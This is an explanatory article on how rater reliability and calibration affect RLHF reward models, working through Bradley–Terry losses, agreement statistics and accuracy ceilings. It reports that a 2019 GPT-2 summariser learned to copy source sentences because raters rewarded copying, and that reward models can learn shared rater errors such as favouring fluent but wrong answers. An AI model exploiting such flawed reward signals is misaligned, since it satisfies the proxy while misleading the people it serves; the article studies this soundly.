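# How the reliability and calibration of human raters affect reward models, and how RLHF models compare with supervised ones

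## How does a reward model learn from human comparisons?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People pick the better of two answers to the same request. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict those picks and gives any answer a single score. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

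*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the method first became popular outside language, when researchers used it on simulated robots and Atari games because they had no reward function to train on. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to a general chat assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert describes it as one of several training stages used today, alongside supervised fine-tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning for tasks where a program can check the answer. He considers the preference stage more complex than supervised fine-tuning, partly because its data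 are noisier and its reward model is only a proxy for the real objective.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual alternative to RLHF and also its usual starting point. People supply example answers, and the model trains to imitate them. Stiennon and colleagues point out that the SFT objective doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a slightly different synonym, and that it trains the model to imitate poor examples as well as good ones. RLHF instead tries to infer the objective behind people's judgements. Chaudhari and colleagues explain that this assumes a numerical score can represent what people want and a neural network can approximate that score.

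### One comparison

Stiennon and colleagues print two machine-written summaries of a Reddit post by a nervous young man who wants tips for his first ever date, a bike ride to the beach the next day. The summary from an SFT model mentions a beach date with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring and do. The summary from their finished RLHF model mentions that it is his first ever date, that they are cycling and that he is nervous, and also asks for tips. A rater might prefer the second summary because it says this is his first date, though another could reasonably prefer the first because it says the two have only just met.

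In the study, raters wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post. They then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. The training loss uses only which summary they preferred, not how confident they were. Bai and colleagues also let raters say how strong each preference was, but they discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

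The reward model starts as a copy of the SFT model with one extra layer on top. It takes in the post and one summary and outputs a number, the summary's score. The training data contain only the raters' choices, with no target scores, so training requires a rule that connects scores to choices.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the loss

The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 and which also serves to rank sports teams from match results. Give each answer a positive strength $p$, and let the probability that A beats B be A's share of the total, $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. Now write each strength as the exponential of a score, $p = e^{r}$, and divide top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$:

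$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the RLHF summary scores 1.4 and the SFT summary 0.4, the score gap is 1 and the predicted probability that a rater prefers the RLHF summary is 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding five points to every answer to one prompt changes no prediction. Stiennon and colleagues could therefore shift their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. For the same reason, comparisons within each prompt cannot determine how scores compare across prompts, and a summary that scores 2 on one post is not necessarily better than a summary that scores 1 on another.

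Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one comparison the loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

and the training minimises its average over the dataset. This is logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it. Take the pair with a gap of 1. If the rater chose the higher-scoring summary, the loss is 0.31. If the rater chose the other one, it is 1.31. The push on the gap is equal to the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the rater did not make: 0.27 upwards for an expected choice, 0.73 downwards for a surprising one. Suppose many raters judge this pair and 73% of them choose the higher-scoring summary. The frequent small pushes up and the rare large pushes down then cancel, and the gap stays at 1.

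Disagreement among raters can be noise, but the reward model also learns from it how far apart two summaries' scores should be. Stiennon and colleagues give an example in which seven raters compared two summaries of a post by a bride-to-be. She writes that she dreads shopping for a wedding dress without her mother, who left when she was 14, and that her bridal party is hard to organise. One summary covers both worries but wrongly reports doubts about trying on dresses. The other is accurate but mentions only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four raters chose the first summary and three chose the second. If all seven choices went into training and nothing else affected the pair, the loss would be lowest when the first summary scored $\log(4/3)$, or about 0.29, higher than the second, which corresponds to a 57% preference for the first.

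Most pairs in that study received only one label. The dataset would then contain one label for the wedding post, recorded in the same way as a label that every rater would have agreed on. The network can recover something like 57% only by pooling over many similar pairs. One label isn't enough to determine whether the rater made a mistake or belonged to a sizeable minority.

This approach also assumes that one number per answer is enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats Bradley–Terry as a local approximation and explicitly makes no claim that human values are scalar or logistic. The score represents whatever the raters were responding to in the answers they saw. In the wedding example, that is an unstated trade-off between accuracy and coverage, which different raters may well make differently.

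### From scores to a policy

The language model in training is called the policy. It writes a summary, the reward model scores the whole summary, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (both studies used one called PPO) changes the policy so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtract a charge from the score:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

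The fraction compares how probable summary $y$ of post $x$ is under the policy with how probable it was under the SFT model. The average of its logarithm over the policy's own summaries is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, so the term is called the KL penalty. The penalty encourages variety and stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output. It also keeps the policy near the sort of text on which the reward model trained. This second effect matters more for rater error, because a reward model has little basis for scoring text unlike anything its raters compared.

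The strength of the penalty depends on $\beta$. In the larger of Stiennon and colleagues' two main runs, $\beta$ was 0.05 and the final divergence was 14, so the average penalty was 0.05 × 14 = 0.7 points. A score gap of 0.7 corresponds to a 67% preference, so this penalty is not small. Bai and colleagues set $\beta$ at 0.001. Their divergences were typically below 100, which kept the penalty under 0.1 points, and they suspected it was unnecessary.

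Best-of-N sampling, which is often compared with RLHF, skips the reinforcement learning. The model generates N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the top one. Bai and colleagues call it rejection sampling and mostly used N = 16. It is a mild form of optimisation. The KL divergence of a best-of-N policy is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 1.8 for N = 16, compared with the 14 above.

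Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one. Bai and colleagues used it to make their starting model act as if it had just read some dialogues with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They describe the procedure as much closer to prompting than to supervised training. Because it is not SFT on human demonstrations, beating a context-distilled model does not show that RLHF beats SFT.

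Elo ratings come from chess and put several models on one scale. People compare answers from two models at a time, and a fitting procedure finds the ratings that best reproduce the win rates. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Elo uses the Bradley–Terry formula in different units. A one-point gap in score equals about 174 Elo points, so a 174-point lead means a 73% preference. Bai and colleagues use Elo only for what raters actually chose and reward model scores for what the reward model predicted. The distinction is worth keeping because the predictions can differ from the choices.

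### What it means for raters to be reliable

The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which two judges choose the same answer. With two answers to choose from, guessing yields 50%. Chance therefore accounts for a good deal of any agreement rate, and Cohen's kappa, a statistic that Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, takes it out:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Raters in the summarisation study agreed with each other about 73% of the time on its main evaluations. If raters choose each side half the time, $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.23/0.5, or 0.46, which puts their agreement a little under halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The same 73% gives a lower kappa when the choices are less balanced. If each rater had picked the left-hand answer on 80% of pairs, chance alone would give 68% agreement,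 and kappa would be only 0.16.

This 73% is also different from the 73% probability of choosing A when the reward gap is 1. If two raters each choose A independently with that probability, they agree (both choose A or both choose B) about 61% of the time.

Agreement between raters shows whether a different rater would give the same label, but raters who share a mistake also agree, so they count as reliable even when the label is wrong. Bai and colleagues, for example, told their raters that lying is not helpful, but found that they still often preferred answers containing web links that did not work.

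Agreement between raters and researchers instead measures whether the raters apply the standard that the researchers had in mind. For Stiennon and colleagues, this is the closest available measure of correctness, because they define the task as producing summaries that they themselves judge to be good. But researchers also disagree with one another, so this measure is not fully reliable.

The direct way to test whether a rater is consistent over time is to show them the same pair again weeks later. Stiennon and colleagues describe a simpler check. Most batches included some comparisons between summaries from the SFT model and human-written ones, and the rate at which raters preferred one source over the other held roughly steady. That is decent evidence that the raters' overall standards didn't drift, but much weaker evidence that their individual labels were consistent. A rater could reverse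 a third of their verdicts from one month to the next, equally in both directions, without changing the average.

### Three meanings of "calibration"

Rater calibration is how closely raters' stated confidence matches how often they are right, or how often others agree with them. When calibrated raters report being 80% sure, they are right on 80% of those pairs. A rater who usually picks the better response but always reports total certainty is accurate but badly calibrated.

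A reward model is calibrated if the probabilities implied by its score gaps match how often raters prefer the higher-scoring answer. For example, raters should have chosen the higher-scoring answer in about 73% of the pairs with a gap near 1. Bai and colleagues test this by plotting the reward model's accuracy against the score gap and comparing the result with the logistic curve. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would predict 50% for every pair, so it would be perfectly calibrated if raters chose the first and second answers equally often, but it couldn't distinguish better answers from worse ones. Reward model calibration is also separate from rater calibration, because the loss above uses the raters' choices but not their stated confidence.

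"Calibration" has a third, everyday meaning, which is bringing people to a shared standard. New raters in the summarisation study went through paid training in which, for some comparisons, they were immediately told which summary the researchers had chosen and why, "to help them calibrate". If such training works, raters agree with the researchers more often, but they don't necessarily get better at telling which of their own judgements are reliable.

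### The same labels train and test the reward model

The usual measure of a reward model is its accuracy on comparisons held back from training, which come from the same raters as the training comparisons. Bai and colleagues, for example, split one dataset into 95% for training and 5% for testing. When choosing between reward models, Stiennon and colleagues tested only on labels above a confidence threshold, which they set for each rater so that they could expect 80% agreement with the researchers who defined the task.

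Random errors in the test labels make a reward model look less accurate than it is, while mistakes that most raters share make a model that has learned them look more accurate. If a tenth of the labels are reversed at random, a reward model that judges every pair correctly scores only 90%. If most raters favor answers with dead links, a reward model that has learned to do the same scores higher than one that has not. More data of the same kind would not expose the problem.

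Comparisons from another source can reveal a reward model's errors. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on comparisons that researchers had written to probe helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It got 86% right overall but was confidently wrong on a few pairs, in which the better answer admitted ignorance and the worse one was thorough, well written and misleading. Bai and colleagues suggest that these errors arose because the human-written text was unlike the model-written answers in the training data, and that may be the whole explanation. But one would also expect this mistake from a network trained on the choices of people who seldom checked the facts.

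## How reliable are the human labels?

Raters can agree with one another and still reward the wrong thing, as an earlier OpenAI summarisation project showed. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained the language model GPT-2 on 60,000 human judgements, in each of which a rater chose among four summaries. The model learned to copy whole sentences from its source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Three raters then compared each of its summaries with a human-written one, and the majority preferred the model's on 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. The researchers disagreed, finding the human-written summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message.

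The raters had some reason to favour copying. Their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy but not to penalise copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and judged 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate, against 8 and 19 for an SFT model. But accuracy can't explain why raters also preferred copies to accurate human-written summaries. A baseline that copies the first three sentences beat the human-written summaries on 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles, and it slightly beat the trained model. OpenAI's post about the study, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), attributes the preference for copies to raters wanting to work as quickly as possible, which they could do by picking whichever summary copied.

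A habit like this doesn't show up in agreement rates. Suppose the three votes on each Reddit post were independent and each had the same chance of going to the model's summary. For that summary to win the majority vote on 96% of posts, each rater must choose it 88% of the time, and two such raters would agree on 79% of pairs. By that measure they would look more reliable than the carefully trained raters in the later study by Stiennon and colleagues, who agreed with each other on 73% of pairs in the main evaluations. Majority voting doesn't correct the habit either, because under these assumptions it turns an 88% preference into a 96% one.

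The pace of data collection made the problem harder to catch. Labelers had to return their labels about 30 minutes after the model wrote the summaries, because training continued in the meantime. OpenAI reports that its team often noticed drops in data quality only after a training run finished.

### Quality control in the summarisation study

Stiennon and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, redesigned the process. They collected labels in large batches and retrained the models between batches, which left time for checks. Before hiring many raters, they did comparisons themselves, discussed disagreements with a few early raters, and then drafted instructions. During paid training, new raters had to reach a minimum speed and a minimum level of agreement with the researchers. The team paid raters by the hour rather than by the comparison, which removed one motive for taking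 shortcuts.

The team kept checking raters after hiring them and dismissed those who performed worst. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the team could see who disagreed with whom and show raters those cases. Researchers occasionally labelled pairs too. Raters could discuss hard comparisons in a chat room, come to office hours or talk to a researcher by video.

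The copying baseline is a rough test of whether this worked. The 2019 raters had overwhelmingly preferred copied sentences on Reddit posts, but simple copying did poorly with the new raters. On news articles, the new raters still preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary, and the researchers generally agreed with them after checking by hand. Some of what looked like rater error in 2019 may therefore have been correct judgments that the news summaries were weak. The change on Reddit is large, but better raters may not be the only cause, because Stiennon and colleagues also filtered the posts for quality and the human-written summaries for length. The team changed so much at once that nobody can say which measure mattered most.

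The later model's own summaries were not mostly copied, but this is weaker evidence because that model started from SFT. When Ziegler and colleagues started from SFT, their model copied whole sentences from Reddit posts only 6% of the time, compared with 71% without SFT. On 80% of posts, their raters still preferred the version that copied more.

### Are the researchers a gold standard?

Stiennon and colleagues' agreement rates leave out pairs on which either judge was indifferent. The rates in the table vary a good deal with the pairs and the people judging them. The ± figures are one standard error.

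| Who | Which pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rater and researcher | Two summaries from the smaller SFT model | 77% ± 2 |
| Two researchers | Two summaries from the smaller SFT model | 73% ± 4 |
| Rater and researcher | Training data, weighted by each rater's output | 73% ± 3 |
| Two raters | Training data | 72% |
| Two researchers | Two varied samples from one RLHF policy | about 65% |
| Two researchers | An SFT sample and a human-written summary | about 80% |
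| Two researchers | Pairs they had discussed | about 95% |

On the pairs from the smaller SFT model, raters agreed with researchers slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other. The 4-point gap is smaller than its standard error of about 4.5 points, so it isn't evidence that the raters were better judges. But the researchers can't always have been right, since they sometimes disagreed with each other, and this makes their labels a poor standard for judging the raters' accuracy.

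Suppose that every pair has a correct answer and that all judges make their mistakes independently. Two researchers who agree 73% of the time are then each right on about 84% of pairs, and a rater who agrees with them 77% of the time is right on about 90%. The rater's flip rate would be about 10%, compared with 23% if we treated the researchers as infallible. Moving the researchers' agreement rate up or down by one standard error gives a flip rate between 6% and 13%. If raters and researchers tended to make the same mistakes, the true rate would be higher than these estimates.

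Agreement also depends on the difficulty of the pairs. Agreement between raters and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient raters on the easiest. Most of that 20-point spread may come from the pairs rather than the raters' skill, because the researchers' agreement with each other varied by 15 points depending on difficulty alone.

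The 95% figure is harder to interpret because discussion may have raised it in different ways. The researchers may have pointed out details that one of them had missed, settled how to trade coverage against brevity, or talked someone out of a reasonable preference. The first two seem likely to account for much of the rise in a small team that had defined the task together. I would not expect the same from strangers, who have no shared definition of the task.

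### Raters chosen for their writing

Bai and colleagues took almost the opposite approach and did not select raters for agreement with the researchers. They guessed that people who wrote well and drew the AI into interesting conversations would be good judges of its answers, and found writing easier to check than labels. They recruited US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and looked closely at the most prolific, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data. They kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, and banned a few whose data were very poor. They later vetted raters from the freelancing site Upwork in a similarly light way. They also let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking.

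When Bai and colleagues measured agreement afterwards, raters and researchers chose the same answer on about 63% of some 320 test pairs. They call this poor compared with the summarisation study and with InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model. If both answers are equally likely to win, 63% gives a kappa of 0.26, about half the 0.54 that corresponds to 77%. These data already excluded pairs on which the rater had expressed only the weakest preference.

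However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how raters were chosen, because one group judged open-ended conversations and the other judged summaries of fewer than 48 tokens. Bai and colleagues also suspect that the 320 pairs were a poor sample, because their reward model scored several points lower on them than on the full test set.

Some of the disagreement was probably noise from individual raters. The largest reward model, trained on the raters' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, perhaps because training on many choices averaged out some individual mistakes. The difference could also be chance, since the standard error with 320 pairs is nearly 3 percentage points. Averaging can't remove habits the raters share, and about 20 people supplied most of the early data.

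People also disagree with researchers on some pairs that researchers wrote to have a right answer. Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness comparisons for which another team had reported an average human score of 75%.

All these rates are for outputs from models of 2022 or earlier. Stronger models may well make rating harder, since two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. The 65% agreement between researchers on samples from a single RLHF policy is some evidence for this. The older rates are therefore a poor guide to how reliably people judge current models, especially on subjects where a rater knows less than the model.

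### Asking the same rater twice

Very different kinds of rater can produce an agreement rate of 73%. If every pair has a correct answer and each rater independently finds it 84% of the time, two raters will agree on 73% of pairs. They will also agree on 73% if nobody makes mistakes but only 46% of pairs are clear-cut and tastes are evenly split on the rest. Showing raters the same pairs a second time would distinguish these cases, because error-prone raters would contradict themselves on 27% of pairs and raters with settled tastes would not contradict themselves at all.

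Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for near-repeats of this kind in two public datasets that use scales of about 100 points. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were. The researchers used a measure of text similarity to find similar items that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of a rater's score shifts. By this criterion, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. Neither result converts directly into a flip rate for comparisons between two answers.

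The PluriHarms rate overstates how often raters contradict themselves. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judge that four of those pairs differ in harmfulness. For example, one prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, and its partner asks what personal details the school keeps on its pupils. It is reasonable to score the second as more harmful. On the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, a rater's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. Even the equivalence of these pairs is debatable, because two prompts about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems received average scores of 80 and 65, so raters as a group reacted to something in the wording.

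PRISM has a similar problem, since only 65 of its 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical replies, and people may reasonably give different scores to different replies. An appendix to the paper also reports a rate of 55% at the same similarity threshold, from a pool of 43,933 pairs, without explaining why it differs from the 20%. If the larger pool contains different replies to the same prompt, many of those score differences are ordinary preferences. The paper's claim that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on more than half of similar pairs fits the larger pool much better than the smaller one.

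The most convincing evidence is a set of 44 cases in which a rater gave the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. The average difference was 35 points. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of the 44 cases to "non-attitudes", meaning that the rater had no real preference and gave a number because the task required one. All 25 involved greetings, other pleasantries or simple facts. They attribute another 14 to preferences that raters constructed on the spot from whatever consideration came to mind. They selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so we can't tell from them how common such inconsistency is. They also accept that people probably hold stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

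The paper's most striking result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The filter measures inconsistency as the variance of a rater's scores within a theme, such as privacy, divided by the variance expected in a random selection of that rater's scores. It does not use the 15-point criterion. But prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are, so a rater who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones could count as inconsistent, while one who gives them all 90 would count as consistent. This may also help explain why the "consistent" half of the raters gave scores 13 points higher on average.

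The simulation behind the claim repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt. Compared with draws from all raters, the majority verdict flipped on 17 prompts when the draws came only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. The paper doesn't show how these counts lead to 18.6%, and that figure is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong. The paper also reports no comparison with a randomly chosen half. Since using only the less consistent raters also flipped verdicts, some of the 17 may be borderline prompts that would flip with almost any change of raters.

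A proper repeat test would not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that for 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to the $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, with enough other items in between that raters don't remember their first answers.

### Are 39% of Anthropic's labels noisy?

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated label noise without collecting new human judgments. They used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a classifier's confident predictions. It flagged 39% of the samples in HH-RLHF, the public dataset from Bai and colleagues, but 3.6% in HelpSteer, in which people score single answers for qualities such as helpfulness.

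Much of this difference may come from how the researchers prepared the data. Their method judges one answer at a time. HelpSteer suits it because each answer has a helpfulness score from 0 to 4. The researchers labelled answers above the median good and the rest bad. HH-RLHF contains only choices between two answers. The paper doesn't explain how those choices became labels for single answers, but it reports 321,600 samples, about twice the roughly 162,000 comparisons that Bai and colleagues describe. Each comparison therefore probably became two samples, with the chosen answer labelled good and the rejected one bad.

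That conversion creates "noise" even when the rater makes no mistakes. Suppose a rater compares two good answers that deserve scores of 2.0 and 1.5, then two bad ones that deserve −1.0 and −1.5, and chooses correctly both times. The good answer at 1.5 is labelled bad because it lost, and the bad answer at −1.0 is labelled good because it won. A classifier that recognised quality perfectly would predict the opposite of these two labels, which are half of the total. A reward model trained on the comparisons themselves avoids this problem because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference in score between two answers to the same prompt.

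The 37% of test pairs on which Anthropic's raters and researchers disagreed doesn't confirm Cleanlab's 39%, though the two figures are close. Disagreement with researchers includes the researchers' own errors and differences of taste, while the Cleanlab figure depends on what a classifier can predict. Pan and colleagues describe the flagged samples only as potentially noisy.

Cleanlab would also miss the kind of error that spoiled the 2019 summaries. A classifier trained on those raters' choices would learn to predict that the copied summary wins. Cleanlab would then flag the few labels that favored the human-written summary, even though the researchers would have considered those labels correct.

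### Slips, instructions, taste and shared errors

Slips are the easiest errors to deal with. In PRISM, a chatbot once repeated the user's question word for word, and the same rater scored this useless reply 1 on one occasion and 47 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the 47 to careless reading or a misunderstanding of the task. If such mistakes are independent, extra labels help cancel them. In the summarisation study, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

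Disagreement caused by unclear instructions can look like disagreement caused by carelessness, but it persists when raters take more care. Stiennon and colleagues gave raters six qualities to weigh, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style, with more weight on those higher on the list. They acknowledged that there were no hard and fast rules for trading one quality against another. A word like "helpful" leaves more room for interpretation. One rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical, and each may apply that reading with perfect consistency. Asking the same raters again would not reveal the difference, and a majority vote would only show which reading was most common.

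Raters might agree more often if they were asked narrower questions. OpenAI suggested asking them to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it, instead of choosing the better of two summaries. Raters who disagree about which fault is worse may still agree that both are faults.

Differences of taste, like the one over accuracy and coverage in the wedding-dress example, remain even when all raters read carefully and understand the question the same way. Either choice can be called an error only if someone has decided which quality matters more. Stiennon and colleagues settled this by making their own judgement the standard. Bai and colleagues mostly left the decision to their raters, so their 63% agreement rate counts some differences of taste as mistakes.

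Errors that raters share are the hardest to find. A test pair that fooled the reward model in the study by Bai and colleagues shows how they can arise. Asked how US presidential elections work, one answer admits ignorance and the other gives a fluent explanation in which there are 270 electors and a candidate needs at least 250 of their votes. The real numbers are 538 and 270. Raters who don't know them and don't look them up will probably make the same mistake and choose the fluent answer.

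## How accurate can a reward model be when its raters disagree?

A reward model can predict a rater's choices more accurately than another rater can. Raters in the summarisation study agreed with each other on 72% of the training pairs, for example, but a reward model could predict their choices more than 72% of the time. Agreement between raters is commonly treated as a limit on accuracy in machine learning, but Richie, Grover and Tsui showed in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (2022) that many real systems had already exceeded it, as did models in their simulations. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites one of their results, in which models scored 67% and people 57% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

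A reward model can agree with a rater more often than two raters agree with each other. Suppose every pair has a correct answer and each rater finds it 80% of the time, making mistakes independently of the others. Two raters are both right on 64% of pairs and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. A reward model that always found the correct answer would agree with a rater on 80%, because only the rater would make mistakes.

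### From agreement to accuracy

If each rater is right with probability $p$, the agreement rate is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

and solving for $p$, on the assumption that raters do better than guessing, gives

$$p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

With $a = 0.72$, the square root is 0.66 and $p$ is 0.83. Raters who agree on 72% of pairs are therefore each right on about 83%, and a perfect reward model would score 83% on their labels. For a large pool of raters who differ in skill, the formula still gives their average accuracy.

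A model that is right on 92% of pairs matches such a rater on only 78%, because the rater mislabels some of the pairs the model gets right. A model that matches the rater on 72% is as accurate as a single rater. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) distinguishes a model's accuracy against the true label, which nobody observes, from its agreement with human labels, and criticizes many benchmarks for confusing the two.

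### When neither answer is correct

For a pair like the two wedding-dress summaries, there may be no correct choice. We can drop the assumption that there is one and give each pair its own probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers A. Let $m$ be the share of raters who prefer the more popular answer in a pair. A reward model does best by predicting that answer, which matches a randomly chosen rater's preference with probability $m$.

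The algebra is simpler with the margin $d = 2m-1$, which is 0 when raters split evenly and 1 when they are unanimous. For one pair,

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1+d^2}{2}, \qquad \text{best accuracy} = \frac{1+d}{2}$$

Now average over all pairs. An overall agreement rate of $a$ fixes the average of $d^2$ at $2a-1$, but the average of $d$ can still vary. It can't be lower than the average of $d^2$, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger. It can't be higher than the square root of that average either, because a mean never exceeds the root mean square. Hence

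$$a \;\le\; \text{best possible accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

For the summarisation data, the best possible accuracy on single labels lies between 72% and 83%. The lower figure is the rate at which raters agree, which many people take to be the upper limit on accuracy.

All three mixtures below produce the same agreement rate.

| How raters split | Agreement | Best possible accuracy |
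|---|---|---|
| 83–17 on every pair | 72% | 83% |
| 95–5 on half the pairs, 63–37 on the other half | 72% | 79% |
| Unanimous on 44% of pairs, 50–50 on the other 56% | 72% | 72% |

In the last mixture, a reward model cannot beat a human rater, because both get the unanimous pairs right and can only guess on the rest. Close splits also make it hard to tell a good judge from a poor one. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* calculates that when the certainty of the labels is only about 60%, people and machines can expect to score about 60%, and almost none will exceed 80% on a test of 100 items or more. Even then, accuracy can exceed the rate at which raters agree, since two raters who each split 60–40 agree on only 52% of pairs.

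These bounds assume that raters judge independently, that the training and test labels come from the same pool of people, and that the reward model has no information about who is judging. The last assumption could fail for chat data. Bai and colleagues' raters also wrote the conversations, so a reward model could conceivably detect a prolific rater's interests from the conversation, predict that person's tastes and exceed the bound.

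Measuring the splits directly from a few labels per pair makes raters look more united than they are. If three raters each toss a coin, they will still divide 3–0 or 2–1, and the majority will contain 75% of them on average. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses the same kind of bias in emotion labels, where the estimated ceiling depends on the estimator when each item has few annotations. The rate at which two raters agree doesn't have this bias, so it is a safer starting point, though it gives only a range.

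### What happens when three raters vote

In the summarisation study, taking the majority vote of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. This result helps show roughly where the true ceiling lies in the range, because the two extreme mixtures would give different results for a three-rater vote.

Suppose researchers choose as other raters do, and 83% of raters prefer one answer and 17% the other on every pair. A majority of three raters then picks the more popular answer on 92% of pairs and a researcher picks it on 83%, so the two should match on about 78%. If raters are instead unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, agreement would stay at 72%, the same as with a single rater, because a majority of three coin tosses is as random as one toss.

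The observed 77% is much closer to the first prediction. For any mixture, the expected gain from a three-person vote is a quarter of the difference between the average of $d^2$ and the average of $d^4$. With 72% agreement, the best possible accuracy would be between 80% and 82% if the gain were exactly 5 points, but could be anywhere from 74% to 80% if the gain were 2 points. Stiennon and colleagues give neither error bars for the 72% and 77% nor the number of pairs used to calculate them, but their other agreement rates with researchers have standard errors of 2 to 4 points.

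A related measurement does have error bars. When raters compared two summaries from the smaller SFT model, two raters agreed 68.6% ± 1.7 of the time, and a rater agreed with the combined choice of at least three others 74.4% ± 2.0 of the time. If raters split in the same proportion on every pair of summaries, a rater would agree with a vote of three others 74.4% of the time, but the figure would stay at 68.6% if every pair were either unanimous or a coin-flip. The exact match with the first prediction is partly luck, given the size of the errors. Still, the rise of nearly 6 points is about twice its standard error if the two measurements are independent, and it is hard to explain if the close calls were all coin-flips.

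The assumption that raters err independently and at the same rate doesn't fully explain these data, however. The raters' 68.6% agreement with each other implies that they are right on about 80% of these pairs, whereas their agreement with researchers on summaries from the same model implied about 90%. Sampling error may account for some of the gap, and the researchers may have labelled a different selection of pairs. The calculations are good enough to rule out a 72% ceiling, but not to estimate a rater's accuracy to within a few points.

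### How well the summarisation reward models did

Stiennon and colleagues measured how often their larger, 6.7-billion-parameter reward model chose the same summary as a rater. In each row of the table, both summaries in a pair came from the same model, so the reward model couldn't score well just by favouring the better model's summaries. The ± figures are one standard error.

| Source of both summaries | Two raters | Reward model and rater | Group of raters and another rater |
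|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller SFT model, Reddit | 68.6% ± 1.7 | 70.8% ± 1.8 | 74.4% ± 2.0 |
| Larger SFT model, Reddit | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 69.7% ± 1.1 | 73.1% ± 2.9 |
| Larger RLHF model, Reddit | 60.4% ± 5.9 | 62.3% ± 2.1 | 66.0% ± 7.6 |
| SFT model trained on news, news articles | 66.9% ± 4.3 | 66.5% ± 1.3 | 74.5% ± 6.8 |

The reward model predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater did, which is a good result. Groups of raters did better than the reward model in all four rows, which suggests that there was more to learn, although most of the differences are small compared with their errors.

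The reward model's accuracy also fell by 7 to 8 points when both summaries came from the RLHF model. Raters agreed with each other less on these pairs, and at 60.4% agreement even the best possible model would score between 60% and 73%. The drop therefore doesn't show on its own that the reward model is less accurate on unfamiliar text.

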